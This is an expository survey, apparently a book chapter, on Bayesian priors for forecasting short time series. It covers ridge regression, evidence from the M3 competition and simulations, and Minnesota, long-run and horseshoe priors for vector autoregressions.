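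A prior can also help more at longer horizons, depending on the series. *Moment bounds and mean squared prediction errors of long-memory time series* (Chan, Huang and Ing, 2013) shows that, for a broad family of models, the error added by estimating the parameters depends only on their number one step ahead, but also on the dependence in the series further ahead. In an AR(1), an error of δ in the coefficient φ changes the h-step forecast by about hφ^(h−1)δ times the latest value. If φ is 0.9 and there are 40 observations, estimating φ adds 2.5% to the squared error one step ahead and 8% ten steps ahead. If φ is 0.6 and there are 12 observations, it adds 8% one step ahead but only 2% five steps ahead, because by then the forecast has nearly returned to the average.

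At long horizons, the average is often the harder thing to estimate. With the shop's 24 months of sales and φ = 0.8, a distant forecast has a squared error of about 2.8σ² from future shocks and another 0.8σ² from uncertainty about the average. The prior worth 25 months of sales cuts the error from the average to 0.4σ² and the total by about 10%, provided the prior mean is within about one prior standard deviation of the true average.

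The effect on distant forecast intervals can be far greater. Suppose 12 observations give an estimate of exactly 0.6 for φ. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that φ is 1 or more is about 4%, which is enough to inflate the variance of a distant forecast enormously. The prior centred on 0.4 cuts that probability to about one in 3,000 and shortens the interval for φ by a third. Neath and Langenfeld scored intervals for a parameter with what amounts to the interval score, and found that about five sixths of the expected penalty for a standard 95% interval came from its length and one sixth from misses. A prior that shortens the interval can therefore improve the score even if it causes a few more misses.

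### Why the prior fades, and when it does not

The weight on the prior in the example is 16/(16 + T). Each new observation adds to the precision of the data but not to that of the prior, so this weight falls as T grows. Two forecasters with prior means of 0 and 0.4 will disagree by 0.23 after 12 observations, 0.03 after 200 and less than 0.01 after 1,000.

A prior's influence on a parameter depends on how many observations inform that parameter. Three years of monthly sales contain 36 observations but only three Decembers. A prior for the December effect that carries as much information as four Decembers still has more than half the weight, and its influence will take decades to fade. If a coefficient drifts, old observations lose their relevance, so the information about its current value stops growing and the prior for how fast it drifts keeps its influence.

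The prior can also stay influential as data accumulate if the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of observations, because each coefficient still has the same amount of data. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, by Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, gives examples of such models in which intuitive priors produce poor estimates although simple non-Bayesian methods work well.

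In some models, no amount of data can determine a parameter's value. Suppose the forecast errors of two series have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The first series might affect the second within the same quarter with a coefficient of 0.5, the second might affect the first, or both effects might be present but smaller, in many possible combinations. A longer series measures the correlation more precisely but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Baumeister and Hamilton (2015), in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, analysed VARs in which economists assume only the signs of such effects. As the sample grows, the posterior narrows to the set of values that fit the correlations, but within that set its density stays proportional to the prior density.

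An ordinary forecast avoids this problem because it needs only the lag coefficients and the correlations between errors, and the data inform both. A forecast of what will happen if the central bank raises interest rates also depends on the direction of the effects. Economists who give those effects different priors can still disagree about the forecast after a century of data.

### Ridge regression and what the full posterior adds

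Ridge regression shrinks estimates without mentioning a prior. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed it for regressions whose regressors move together, which makes least-squares estimates unstable. The method adds a positive number k to each diagonal entry of X′X, so the estimate is

(X′X + kI)⁻¹X′y

Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals plus k times the sum of squared coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a smaller expected total squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. For small k, the variance falls roughly in proportion to k while the squared bias grows only with k², so a little shrinkage reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

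The proof doesn't identify the best k, which for a single coefficient with true value β is σ²/β² and so depends on the unknown β. Hoerl and Kennard accepted that choosing k amounts to assuming some limit on the size of the coefficients. They also noted that each ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/k. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) states the same equality for any number of observations and coefficients. With σ = 1, the prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.2 gives the same estimate as ridge regression with k = 25. For φ = 0.6 and 12 observations, the best k is 2.8 and any k up to 6.5 beats least squares, but k = 25 more than doubles the squared error.

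Ridge regression also shrinks a combination of coefficients less when the data measure it better. It multiplies the least-squares estimate for each independent direction in the data by h/(h + k), where h measures the information about that direction (the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). In the AR(2) example above, where the prior corresponds to k = 4, ridge regression keeps 95% of the estimated sum of the two coefficients but only half of the estimated difference between them.

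The two methods therefore give the same point forecast but differ in how they treat uncertainty. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) explains that the ridge estimate is random because it varies with the data, whereas a Bayesian takes the data as given and treats the coefficients as uncertain. In the AR(1) example with the prior centred on 0.4, the ridge estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10 across samples, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.15. The smaller figure leaves out the bias from shrinkage. A nominal 95% interval based on it contains the true φ in only 79% of samples, compared with 97% for the posterior interval. But the posterior interval is also unreliable when the prior is badly wrong. With the prior centred on 0, it contains the true φ in only 32% of samples.

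The posterior can also include uncertainty about how much to shrink, as with the hierarchical prior that Katz and colleagues tested. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) uses such a prior for ridge regression, instead of choosing k by testing forecasts on held-out observations. An equation with 80 coefficients provides plenty of evidence about their typical size. An AR(1) has only one coefficient, so 12 observations of a single series provide almost no evidence about how much to shrink it.

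## Experiments on single short series

The break-even condition for a prior assumes that the forecaster has the right model. Nobody knows whether that is true for a real series, so researchers test a method by hiding the last part of the series, forecasting it and measuring the error. These tests usually compare methods that differ in several ways. The Bayesian method has a prior and averages over parameter values, while the other method uses a single estimate, and the Bayesian model may also have fewer parameters. Any of these differences could explain a better score.

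### The least data a seasonal model can use

Without a prior, a forecaster cannot fit a seasonal model until the series reaches a minimum length. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss this minimum for three common types of model. Exponential smoothing with a trend and a season needs at least nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations. The monthly model has 16 unknowns: three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and 11 free seasonal effects. Estimating the size of the errors takes at least one more observation.

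The usual monthly ARIMA model needs at least 16 observations. ARIMA models subtract earlier values from later ones to remove trends and seasonal patterns, then predict what remains from its own past and from past forecast errors. The usual monthly model loses 13 observations to the subtraction and has two coefficients to estimate.

Below the minimum sample size, seasonal estimates have infinite margins of error, according to a summary in Foresight (2007). Just above it they are still poor. In 17 months, only five calendar months occur twice, and for the other seven it is hard to distinguish a seasonal effect from a one-off shock. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* warns that, with too little data, the risk of finding a season that does not exist is much higher than the risk of missing a real one.

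A prior with finite variance removes the hard minimum on the number of observations, as it does for a regression with more coefficients than observations. The forecast for a month with little data then comes mostly from the prior.

### Two years of electricity use

In *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, de Alba and Mendoza use two years of monthly data to forecast average household electricity use in Iowa City for the whole of 1978. Two years is only seven months more than the minimum for exponential smoothing.

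Their model assumes that each part of the year has a stable share of the yearly total. If January has had 8% of the total in past years, the forecaster divides this January's figure by 0.08 to forecast the total for this year. At the end of June, the forecaster divides the total for the first six months by their usual share. The only unknowns in any month are that share and how much it varies from year to year. The model needs no term for growth, because the months observed so far reflect any higher level of use in the new year.

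De Alba and Mendoza fitted this model and an ARIMA model to data from 1976 and 1977, and updated their forecasts of the 1978 total after each month. They then repeated this with data going back to 1971. The table gives the average percentage error of the forecasts made from January to November.

| Data used | Bayesian share model | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03% | 7.98% |
| 7 years | 1.16% | 0.53% |

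With two years of data, the ARIMA forecasts were unstable. The January and February forecasts were within 2% of the true total of 6,118 kilowatt-hours, but the May forecast was 4,928 and the July forecast 7,275. The September forecast was 691 kilowatt-hours too high, even though only three months remained. If those months made up about a quarter of the year's use, the model overstated their use by about 45%. Five months accounted for 87% of ARIMA's total error.

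The share model's advantage came from having very few unknowns and from assuming that the shares are stable, not from its prior, which was noninformative. De Alba and Mendoza argue that the prior has to be noninformative when the series is short, so that the few data determine the forecasts. This is the opposite of using a prior to replace missing observations. Dividing by the average share of the past two years would have given nearly the same forecasts without any Bayesian calculation.

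The same assumption explains why five more years of data did not help the share model. Two years were enough to estimate its few unknowns, and the older years may have had different shares. With seven years of data, its forecasts from January to March were 2.0% to 2.7% too high, while with two years they were within 1.5%. ARIMA could use the longer series to estimate how the pattern evolved. De Alba and Mendoza note that a more elaborate Bayesian model might also have done better with seven years.

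This is weak evidence because it covers one series and one target year. All 11 forecasts are for the same total, so they amount to little more than one test. De Alba and Mendoza report similar results for other series, and for exponential smoothing in place of ARIMA, but give no figures.

They also leave out the simplest alternative, repeating the previous year's total. In their other example, foreign tourists visiting Mexico, forecasts of the 1991 total using shares from 1989 and 1990 missed by 2.5% on average. Repeating the 1990 total would have missed by 0.6%.

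### Ten parameters and 14 observations

The M3 competition offers a much larger test. Its organisers asked forecasters to predict the last part of each of 3,003 series from business, economics and demography. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) tests a Bayesian model on the same series.

Their table of series lengths includes the observations held back for testing. It lists the yearly series as 20 to 47 observations long, but the models had only 14 to 41 because the last six were held back. *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing model* (Long, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2024) gives the lengths without the held-back data: 14 to 41 for yearly series, 16 to 64 for quarterly, 48 to 126 for monthly and 63 to 96 for a mixed category called "other". The minimum of 14 for yearly series agrees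 with the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

For series without a season, the model of Smyl and colleagues forecasts the next value as

l + γ·l^ρ + λ·b

The current level, l, is a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most, and b is a similar average of recent changes. The middle term lets growth depend on the level. If ρ is 0 the series grows along a straight line, if ρ is 1 it grows exponentially, and values in between give growth between the two. The errors follow a Student t distribution, which allows for outliers, and their spread can increase with the level. The model has ten parameters, which is a lot for 14 observations.

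The priors are weak. Those on γ and λ are Cauchy distributions, which favour small values but have very fat tails. Most others are uniform or nearly uniform within fixed limits, such as −0.5 to 1 for ρ.

Smyl and colleagues fitted this flexible model by both Bayesian methods and maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They fitted a simple trend model both ways too. It has five parameters: two smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting trend and the error variance. The last row of the table gives results for an automatic procedure that chooses among many exponential smoothing models, each fitted by maximum likelihood. The interval score is calculated for 90% intervals and is divided by the average error of a naive forecast on the past data. Lower is better in every column.

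| Model and method | Yearly sMAPE | Yearly MASE | Yearly interval score | Other sMAPE | Other MASE | Other interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, maximum likelihood | 18.72 | 3.07 | 28.66 | 4.77 | 1.95 | 11.37 |
| Simple, Bayesian | 15.94 | 2.81 | 21.76 | 4.71 | 2.09 | 12.96 |
| Flexible, maximum likelihood | 21.49 | 3.29 | 27.77 | 5.01 | 2.13 | 15.82 |
| Flexible, Bayesian | 15.18 | 2.48 | 17.38 | 4.25 | 1.72 | 10.69 |
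| Automatic choice, maximum likelihood | 17.00 | 2.86 | 21.80 | 4.37 | 1.81 | 10.93 |

Compared with maximum likelihood, the Bayesian fit cut sMAPE on the yearly series by 15% for the simple model and 29% for the flexible one. Switching from the simple model to the flexible one made the forecasts 15% worse under maximum likelihood but 5% better under the Bayesian fit. The extra parameters captured real structure in these series, but maximum likelihood could not estimate them well enough to improve the forecasts.

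On the longer "other" series, the simple model gained almost nothing from the Bayesian fit. Its sMAPE fell by 1%, its MASE rose by 7% and its interval score rose by 14%. We would expect this with five parameters and at least 63 observations, because a prior has less influence as a series gets longer.

The flexible model still gained 15% on those series, which is more than estimation error can easily explain. Leeb's formula applies only roughly here, but it implies that estimating ten parameters from 80 observations raises the RMSE by about 7%, and no prior would remove all of that. The optimizer probably accounts for some of the rest. Smyl and colleagues ran the maximum likelihood fit inside software written for standard exponential smoothing, and they called its performance unimpressive. A numerical search can stop at poor parameter values when the likelihood is nearly flat or has several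 peaks.

### Intervals, run times and the comparison with the competitors

The Bayesian intervals for the yearly series were better than the standard ones but still too narrow. The percentages that Smyl and colleagues report imply that their nominal 90% intervals contained 85% of the outcomes, compared with 79% for automatic exponential smoothing and 73% for automatic ARIMA. But on monthly series all three methods contained between 86% and 87%, and on quarterly series the Bayesian intervals contained 78%, against 82% for exponential smoothing. The Bayesian model had the better interval score in every category, though on monthly series by only about 1%.

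Long and colleagues revised the model and allowed the errors to have fatter tails. Coverage on yearly series then rose to 89%, and the interval score improved from 17.38 to 16.47.

The original software took 50 seconds for an average yearly series, while maximum likelihood took about a hundredth of a second. Long and colleagues wrote a specialized Gibbs sampler and timed it against the original software on one machine. The average time per series fell from 60 seconds to under five for yearly series and from 374 seconds to 11 for quarterly series. At those speeds, all 3,003 series would take about nine hours instead of nearly a week. The new sampler is practical for a few hundred series but slow for a retailer with a million products.

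The Bayesian model's sMAPE was lower than that of the best entrant in each category of the original competition, by 7.6% on yearly series, 3% on "other" series and about 1% on quarterly and monthly series. The lead was largest on the yearly series, which were the shortest, but most of it there depended on a better description of growth. When Smyl and colleagues removed the growth term γ·l^ρ, the yearly sMAPE rose from 15.18 to 16.23, close to the best entrant's 16.42.

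The original entrants also forecast without knowing the outcomes, which have been public for more than twenty years. Smyl and colleagues chose their parameter limits partly because those limits gave good forecasts in practice, so it is hard to rule out some tuning to this collection.

### Estimating persistence from 10 to 100 observations

Simulations can show how far an estimate is from the truth, which competition data cannot because their true parameters are unknown. Krone and colleagues simulated 475,000 AR(1) series with 10, 25, 40, 50 or 100 observations and values of φ from −0.9 to 0.9. They compared four non-Bayesian estimates, including least squares and maximum likelihood, with the posterior mean under two priors. One was the uniform prior already described. The other was a reference prior that favours strong dependence, with a density 2.3 times as high at φ = 0.9 as at zero.

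With 25 or more observations, the estimate under the reference prior had the smallest bias at every value of φ. Its spread across samples was the largest of all the methods when φ lay between about −0.6 and 0.6, and the smallest when φ was above 0.8 or below −0.8, where the prior puts more of its weight. By 100 observations the methods hardly differed.

With ten observations, every method did badly. When φ was 0.9, least squares gave an estimate greater than 1 in absolute value in 15% of samples. The priors ruled out such estimates but added little other information. In a pilot study with ten observations, Krone and colleagues reported the average estimate and its standard deviation for three values of φ, from which the RMSE can be calculated.

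| True φ | Average estimate, uniform prior | RMSE, uniform prior | Average estimate, reference prior | RMSE, reference prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The reference prior gave less bias when φ was −0.5 or 0.5, but it never gave a smaller RMSE. With errors of this size, a series with no dependence will often give an estimate of 0.3 or −0.3, so dependence is hard to detect. With 25 observations, the reference-prior method found a positive φ at least 80% of the time only when φ was 0.6 or more, and the other methods did so only when it was 0.7 or more. With 100 observations, a φ of 0.3 was enough.

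In the pilot study, the prior on the series' average also affected the estimates of φ. When Krone and colleagues widened that prior from a standard deviation of 2 to 5, the estimates for φ = 0.5 rose from 0.38 to 0.42 under the uniform prior and from 0.46 to 0.53 under the reference prior. The likely reason is the same as for Schotman and Van Dijk's unit-root result. When φ is close to 1, almost any average fits the data, so a wider prior on the average adds more weight to high values of φ. Krone and colleagues considered these changes small, and they are small compared with the spread of the estimates. But the reference-prior estimate went from slightly too low to slightly too high, so its low bias at this length depended partly on the prior for the average.

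Krone and colleagues also fitted the AR(1) to series that had an additional moving-average term. The error in the estimates of φ grew with the size of the omitted term and was nearly the same for Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimation. For example, if φ is 0.6 and the moving-average coefficient is 0.45, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.77, and an AR(1) fitted to a long series will have a coefficient close to 0.77. This is a poor estimate of φ, but it gives the best one-step-ahead forecasts an AR(1) can make.

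The study measured estimates, not forecasts, and even a much better estimate of φ usually improves a one-step forecast only slightly.

### Simulations in which the prior is right

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, tested how much a correct prior can help. They drew parameter values from a chosen distribution, simulated a series from each, and trained a neural network to recover the parameters with the smallest average squared error. The posterior mean, with the chosen distribution as the prior, minimizes this error, so the network is a fast approximation to a Bayesian estimate.

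Montero-Manso and Scharth's smallest experiment used series of 16 observations and simple exponential smoothing, which has a level but no trend or season. The only parameter to compare was the smoothing weight α. At α = 0 the forecast ignores recent changes in level, and at α = 1 it repeats the last value. They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared maximum likelihood, a standard Bayesian program with the same uniform prior, and three versions of the network. Maximum likelihood did well when α was near zero and worse elsewhere, and its estimates were too low on average. The Bayesian estimates leaned towards 0.5. No method was best for every value of α.

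The network trained for average accuracy beat the Bayesian program except when α was near 0.5. In theory, no estimator can beat the exact posterior mean on average over the prior used to compute it. Montero-Manso and Scharth attribute the gap to problems the program's MCMC sampler had near the ends of α's range. A published comparison can therefore understate what a Bayesian method would achieve with exact computation.

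The gains were larger with more parameters. For quarterly series of 11 to 64 observations with a level, a trend and a season, the network cut the squared error of the three smoothing weights by 66%, 74% and 80% compared with maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood had a squared error of 0.060 for the level weight, 0.162 for the trend weight and 0.134 for the seasonal weight. Always guessing 0.5 for a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives a squared error of 0.083, so ignoring the data would have given better estimates of the trend and seasonal weights.

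For an AR(5) with 12 to 64 observations, the network's squared error, summed over the five coefficients, was 36% lower than that of maximum likelihood. The true values were drawn from the prior, so these figures show the benefit of a correct prior. Even then, maximum likelihood was better over part of the range, as the break-even condition implies for true values far from the centre of the prior. The network's advantage shrank as the series grew longer.

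Montero-Manso and Scharth then applied a network trained only on simulations to the 1,001 real series of the M1 competition, from which Hyndsight had taken its 144 very short ones. The network's average absolute percentage error was 17.33, 7% lower than the 18.55 for exponential smoothing fitted by maximum likelihood. But a non-Bayesian fit that minimized the average error one to three steps ahead reached 17.63, so most of the improvement did not require a prior.

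### Simpler models, averaging and the prior

The M3 results give a rough estimate of how much a forecaster could gain from a simpler model alone. The automatic procedure has no prior, but it can drop or damp the trend when the data do not support one. On the yearly series its sMAPE was 17.00, compared with 18.72 for the simple trend model. This reduction is 62% of the one that the Bayesian fit achieved. The procedure's interval score was almost the same as that of the Bayesian fit, at 21.80 compared with 21.76.

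For very short series, such a procedure leaves few parameters in the model. In a later count for the same 144 series, *Forecasting very short time series* reports that the automatically chosen model had no coefficients for 54 of them. The Bayesian alternative keeps the parameters and limits their influence. On the yearly M3 series, the flexible Bayesian model did 11% better than the automatically chosen one.

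For forecasts that are close to linear in the parameters, like those of Spanish growth, averaging over the parameters mainly changes the intervals. Exponential smoothing is different because its weight α has limits. Suppose 16 observations are almost as compatible with α = 0.4 as with α = 0. Maximum likelihood may choose zero and ignore a recent change in level. A Bayesian forecast averages over the plausible weights and so allows for part of the change, even under a uniform prior. Averaging then improves the point forecast too. The limits on the weight are part of the prior, so the prior still helps to determine the result.

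To separate the effect of the prior from the effect of averaging over the parameters, a researcher would need to add two versions to the M3 comparison. One would use the prior but forecast from only the single most probable set of parameter values, and the other would average over the parameters under a prior as flat as the model allows. Smyl and colleagues tested neither, so their 15% and 29% gains reflect the prior and the averaging together, and partly the simulation method that replaced the optimizer.

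Long and colleagues compared a horseshoe prior on the seasonal effects with a Cauchy prior, keeping the model, data and sampler the same. They gave the yearly series a false season that repeated every four years. On these series, sMAPE was 15.37 with the horseshoe and 15.56 with the Cauchy when the error variance could change with the level, and 15.35 and 15.81 when it was constant. The horseshoe thus reduced the error by 1% to 3%. On the monthly series, which have real seasons and at least four years of data, the two priors' errors differed by less than 0.2%.

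## Priors for vector autoregressions with many coefficients

The flexible model of the M3 series had ten parameters, few enough for its designers to think about each one. A VAR of 20 quarterly series with four lags has 1,620 coefficients, and no forecaster has a separate opinion about, for example, the effect of housing starts three quarters ago on wages today. An unrestricted VAR treats all values of every coefficient as equally likely. Todd, in *Improving Economic Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregression*, points out that this is usually vaguer than what the modeller believes. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, add that a very loose prior favours explosive models, which forecast erratically. They instead generated the prior for every coefficient from a rule with a few adjustable numbers.

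### The Minnesota prior, coefficient by coefficient

The rule became known as the Minnesota prior, after the state where its inventors worked. It starts from the observation that a random walk with drift (last period's value plus a constant) forecasts many economic series surprisingly well. The prior therefore centres every equation on that forecast and lets the data pull the coefficients away from it. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Large Bayesian VARs*, give the means and variances, which amount to the following for equation i:

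- The coefficient on the series' own first lag has mean 1. If the series tends to return to its average, as growth rates do, the mean is 0 instead.
- All other lag coefficients have mean 0.
- The coefficient on the series' own lag k has standard deviation λ/k.
- The coefficient on lag k of another series j has standard deviation w·(λ/k)·(σ_i/σ_j), where w lies between 0 and 1.
- The constant has a nearly flat prior.

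Here λ is the overall tightness, and w gives the past of other series less influence than a series' own past. The ratio σ_i/σ_j corrects for differences in units. Forecasters usually set each σ to the residual standard deviation of an autoregression fitted to that series alone, which departs slightly from the principle that a prior should not use the data.

For example, a model of log output and inflation might have four lags, λ = 0.2, w = 0.5, and σ equal to 0.9 percentage points for output and 0.3 for inflation.

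| Coefficient | Prior mean at lag 1 | Standard deviation, lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on its own past | 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Output on past inflation | 0 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Inflation on its own past | 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Inflation on past output | 0 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The prior is much looser for the effect of inflation on output than for the reverse only because output's typical surprises are larger. With a coefficient of 0.3, a typical inflation surprise of 0.3 points moves the output forecast by 0.09 points, a tenth of output's typical surprise. With a coefficient of 0.033, a typical output surprise of 0.9 points moves the inflation forecast by 0.03 points, which is also a tenth of inflation's typical surprise.

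As with the AR(1), the forecaster can impose this prior by adding artificial observations. The one for output's own first lag has a past value of σ/λ = 4.5 and a current value of 4.5, and the one for its second lag has a past value of 9 and a current value of 0. The prior is strong. If the lagged values varied about as much as the shocks, it would be worth 25 observations for a series' own first lag and 400 for its fourth, though fewer for a persistent series.

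### Sums of coefficients and long-run levels

The Minnesota prior treats the lag coefficients as independent, so it controls long-run behaviour poorly. In the example, the sum of output's four own-lag coefficients has a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The prior therefore gives the sum an even chance of exceeding 1, which would make a single series explosive. Doan and colleagues acknowledged that their real beliefs gave less weight to explosive models. They kept the normal distribution because it was convenient and because data from a non-explosive series provide clear evidence against such coefficients, though this evidence is weaker when the series is short.

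They therefore added a prior on the sums themselves, which says that a series' own lag coefficients sum to about 1 and the coefficients on each other series sum to about 0. This again takes artificial observations, one for each series. In the observation for inflation, inflation has stood at its average level in all four past quarters, every other series has stood at zero, and inflation then stays where it was. To see the effect, write the VAR in changes:

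Δy(t) = c + Π·y(t−1) + (terms in past changes) + error(t)

The matrix Π equals the sum of the lag matrices minus the identity matrix, and it determines how the levels of the series influence their next changes. The sum-of-coefficients prior shrinks Π towards zero, which weakens the influence of the levels and moves the model towards a VAR in differences.

A companion prior for the long-run mean adds a single artificial period in which all the series together start at their initial levels ȳ and stay there, this time with the constant included. For one series with one lag, this implies that c + φȳ is about ȳ, so c is about (1 − φ)ȳ. The long-run mean c/(1 − φ) is then close to ȳ, unless φ is 1 and the series has no long-run mean. The same artificial observation served earlier as a rough substitute for modelling the first value of an AR(1).

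Forecasters need such priors because an estimated VAR can mistake slow random movements for a predictable journey from the starting values. Without shocks, an AR(1) that starts at y(1) follows the path

m + φ^(t−1)·(y(1) − m), with m = c/(1 − φ)

Suppose an interest rate starts at 2%, and the estimates are a mean of m = 6% and a quarterly autoregressive coefficient of φ = 0.95. Even without any shocks, the model then predicts that the rate will rise to about 5.5% over the next ten years. A flat prior does not penalize these estimates, because the calculation takes the first value as given, however far it is from m.

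The problem grows with the size of the model, because the path of a VAR with n series and p lags combines np such curves. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, fitted a VAR with seven series and five lags to forty years of American data starting in 1955. With a flat prior, the fitted model implied that most of the long rise and fall of interest rates was predictable in 1955, as were the extremely low rates around 2010. A Minnesota prior of conventional tightness produced similar paths.

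Their remedy uses economic theory to decide how strongly to shrink the coefficients. In most models of growth, output and investment share a common trend, and the ratio of investment to output returns to a stable level. A ratio far below that level should therefore help to forecast investment, but the common trend should not. The prior is centred on no effect for either of these combinations of output and investment. The standard deviation of each effect, in units of the shock's standard deviation, is a tightness parameter divided by the combination's initial value.

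If log output starts at 5.5, log investment starts at 4 and the tightness number is 1, the sum of the two logs is 9.5 and their difference, investment minus output, is −1.5. The long-run prior then has standard deviations of 0.11 for the trend and 0.67 for the ratio, while the sum-of-coefficients prior has a standard deviation of 0.15 for both. With investment shocks of 2%, an investment ratio 10% below normal could plausibly add about 0.13 percentage points a quarter to investment growth under the long-run prior, but only 0.03 points under the sum-of-coefficients prior.

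Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the prior shrinks a ratio too strongly when the ratio is stable around a very large average, because its initial value is then large. This is one reason they let the data set the tightness separately for each combination.

### Letting the data choose the tightness

The marginal likelihood, which sets the weights in model averaging, can also serve to choose the tightness. It splits exactly into a product of forecasts:

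p(y) = p(y(1)) · p(y(2) | y(1)) · … · p(y(T) | y(1), …, y(T−1))

The marginal likelihood is the product of the predictive densities that the model gave to each observation, using only the earlier ones. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the sum of the one-step log scores over the whole sample. Choosing the tightness with the highest marginal likelihood selects the prior that would have given the best one-step forecasts of the past, as measured by the log score.

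A prior that is too loose hurts the early forecasts most. Consider an equation with 80 regressors, each about as large as a typical shock, and a shock variance of 1. If the coefficients have a prior standard deviation of 1, the first forecast has a variance of 81. If the prior standard deviation is 0.05, the variance is 1.2. An outcome typical of the forecast with the smaller variance has about five times as high a density under the tight prior as under the loose one. The gap narrows as the data accumulate, but the early losses still count in the cumulative score.

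Suppose the regressors are independent, each least-squares estimate has sampling variance V, and every coefficient has the same prior variance τ². The estimates then scatter around the prior means with variance V + τ². The best tightness is the τ² that maximizes the marginal likelihood, which happens when V + τ² equals the average squared distance between the estimates and the prior means. With 100 observations, V is about 0.01. If the average squared distance is 0.0125, then τ² is 0.0025, and each estimate moves 80% of the way to its prior mean.

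The average over 80 coefficients is uncertain by about 16%, so τ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.07. If all 20 equations share one tightness, the average covers 1,600 coefficients and the range narrows to 0.045 to 0.054.

Giannone and colleagues prefer to treat the tightness as an unknown with its own prior and to average over its posterior, an approach they proposed in 2015. Their priors are conjugate, which makes the marginal likelihood quick to compute. Doan and colleagues described the same idea in 1983, but they had to search over settings by hand, and each setting took a minute on a Cray-1 supercomputer and cost about $30.

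In one model with ten monthly series and six lags, one-step forecast accuracy barely changed even when the overall tightness of the prior varied by an order of magnitude. Forecasts 12 months ahead were most accurate with a somewhat tighter prior than forecasts one month ahead. A forecaster interested in long horizons may therefore want more shrinkage than maximizing the marginal likelihood gives.

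### Why larger models need tighter priors

For a long time economists did not think the Minnesota prior was enough on its own for large models. When Litterman built a forty-variable model for policy analysis, he also excluded most of the possible effects, leaving roughly ten variables per equation. Bańbura and colleagues showed that such exclusions are unnecessary if the prior gets tighter as the model grows.

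The reason is that a prior on individual coefficients implies a prior on their joint effect. If the lagged values are about as large as the shocks and w is 1, the forecast's deviation from a random walk has a prior variance of nλ²(1 + 1/4 + … + 1/p²) times the shock variance. The table shows this multiple for the 13 lags and the values of λ that Bańbura and colleagues used.

| Series | λ | Expected movement | Expected movement if λ stayed at 0.262 |
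|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.262 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 131 | 0.035 | 0.3 | 14.1 |

With a fixed λ, the prior for the largest model implies that the predictable part of each series is 14 times as variable as the unpredictable part, which contradicts the view that a random walk is a good first guess. To keep this ratio constant as the number of series n grows, λ must fall in proportion to 1/√n, or by a factor of 4.3 between 7 and 131 series.

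Bańbura and colleagues cut λ by a factor of 7.5. They chose each λ so that the model fitted three key series in the 1960s as closely as a three-variable VAR estimated by least squares, then kept it fixed until 2003. They did not use the marginal likelihood. A larger model can fit past shocks more closely, so it needs more shrinkage to give the same fit. The target is somewhat arbitrary, since it is the fit of a small model with too many lags, but their conclusions were much the same for a range of other targets.

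Even such heavy shrinkage preserves information from the extra series if the series move together. Suppose every pair of the 131 series has a correlation of 0.7, and consider only the first lag and 120 months of data. The data then provide 11,040 units of information about the effect of the series' common movement and 36 about any contrast between them, while the prior provides 816 about each. By the ridge formula, the posterior keeps 93% of the estimated effect of the common movement and 4% of the estimated effect of a contrast. Bańbura and colleagues credit an earlier paper by De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin with the general result.

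### Priors that judge each coefficient separately

The Minnesota prior shrinks coefficients in a pattern fixed in advance, most strongly where they are expected to matter least. The version in *Shrinkage Priors for Bayesian Vectorautoregressions featuring Stochastic Volatility*, a guide to a software package, estimates separate tightness values from the data for own lags and for the lags of other series, but shrinkage within each group still follows the fixed pattern. If one coefficient in a thousand is large for reasons the pattern does not account for, the prior shrinks it as strongly as the rest.

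Global-local priors allow for such exceptions. In the horseshoe prior, coefficient j is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ·ℓ_j. The overall scale τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero. The local scale ℓ_j has a half-Cauchy distribution, with a median of 1 and a tail so fat that very large values are quite possible. When the data show a large effect, the posterior raises ℓ_j for that coefficient and nearly stops shrinking it.

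The table compares a horseshoe prior with τ = 0.01 and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, for estimates with a standard error of 0.1.

| Least-squares estimate | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.313 |

The normal prior shrinks every estimate to a fifth of its size. The horseshoe shrinks an estimate that could easily be noise to 7% of its size, but shrinks one that is four standard errors from zero only to 78%.

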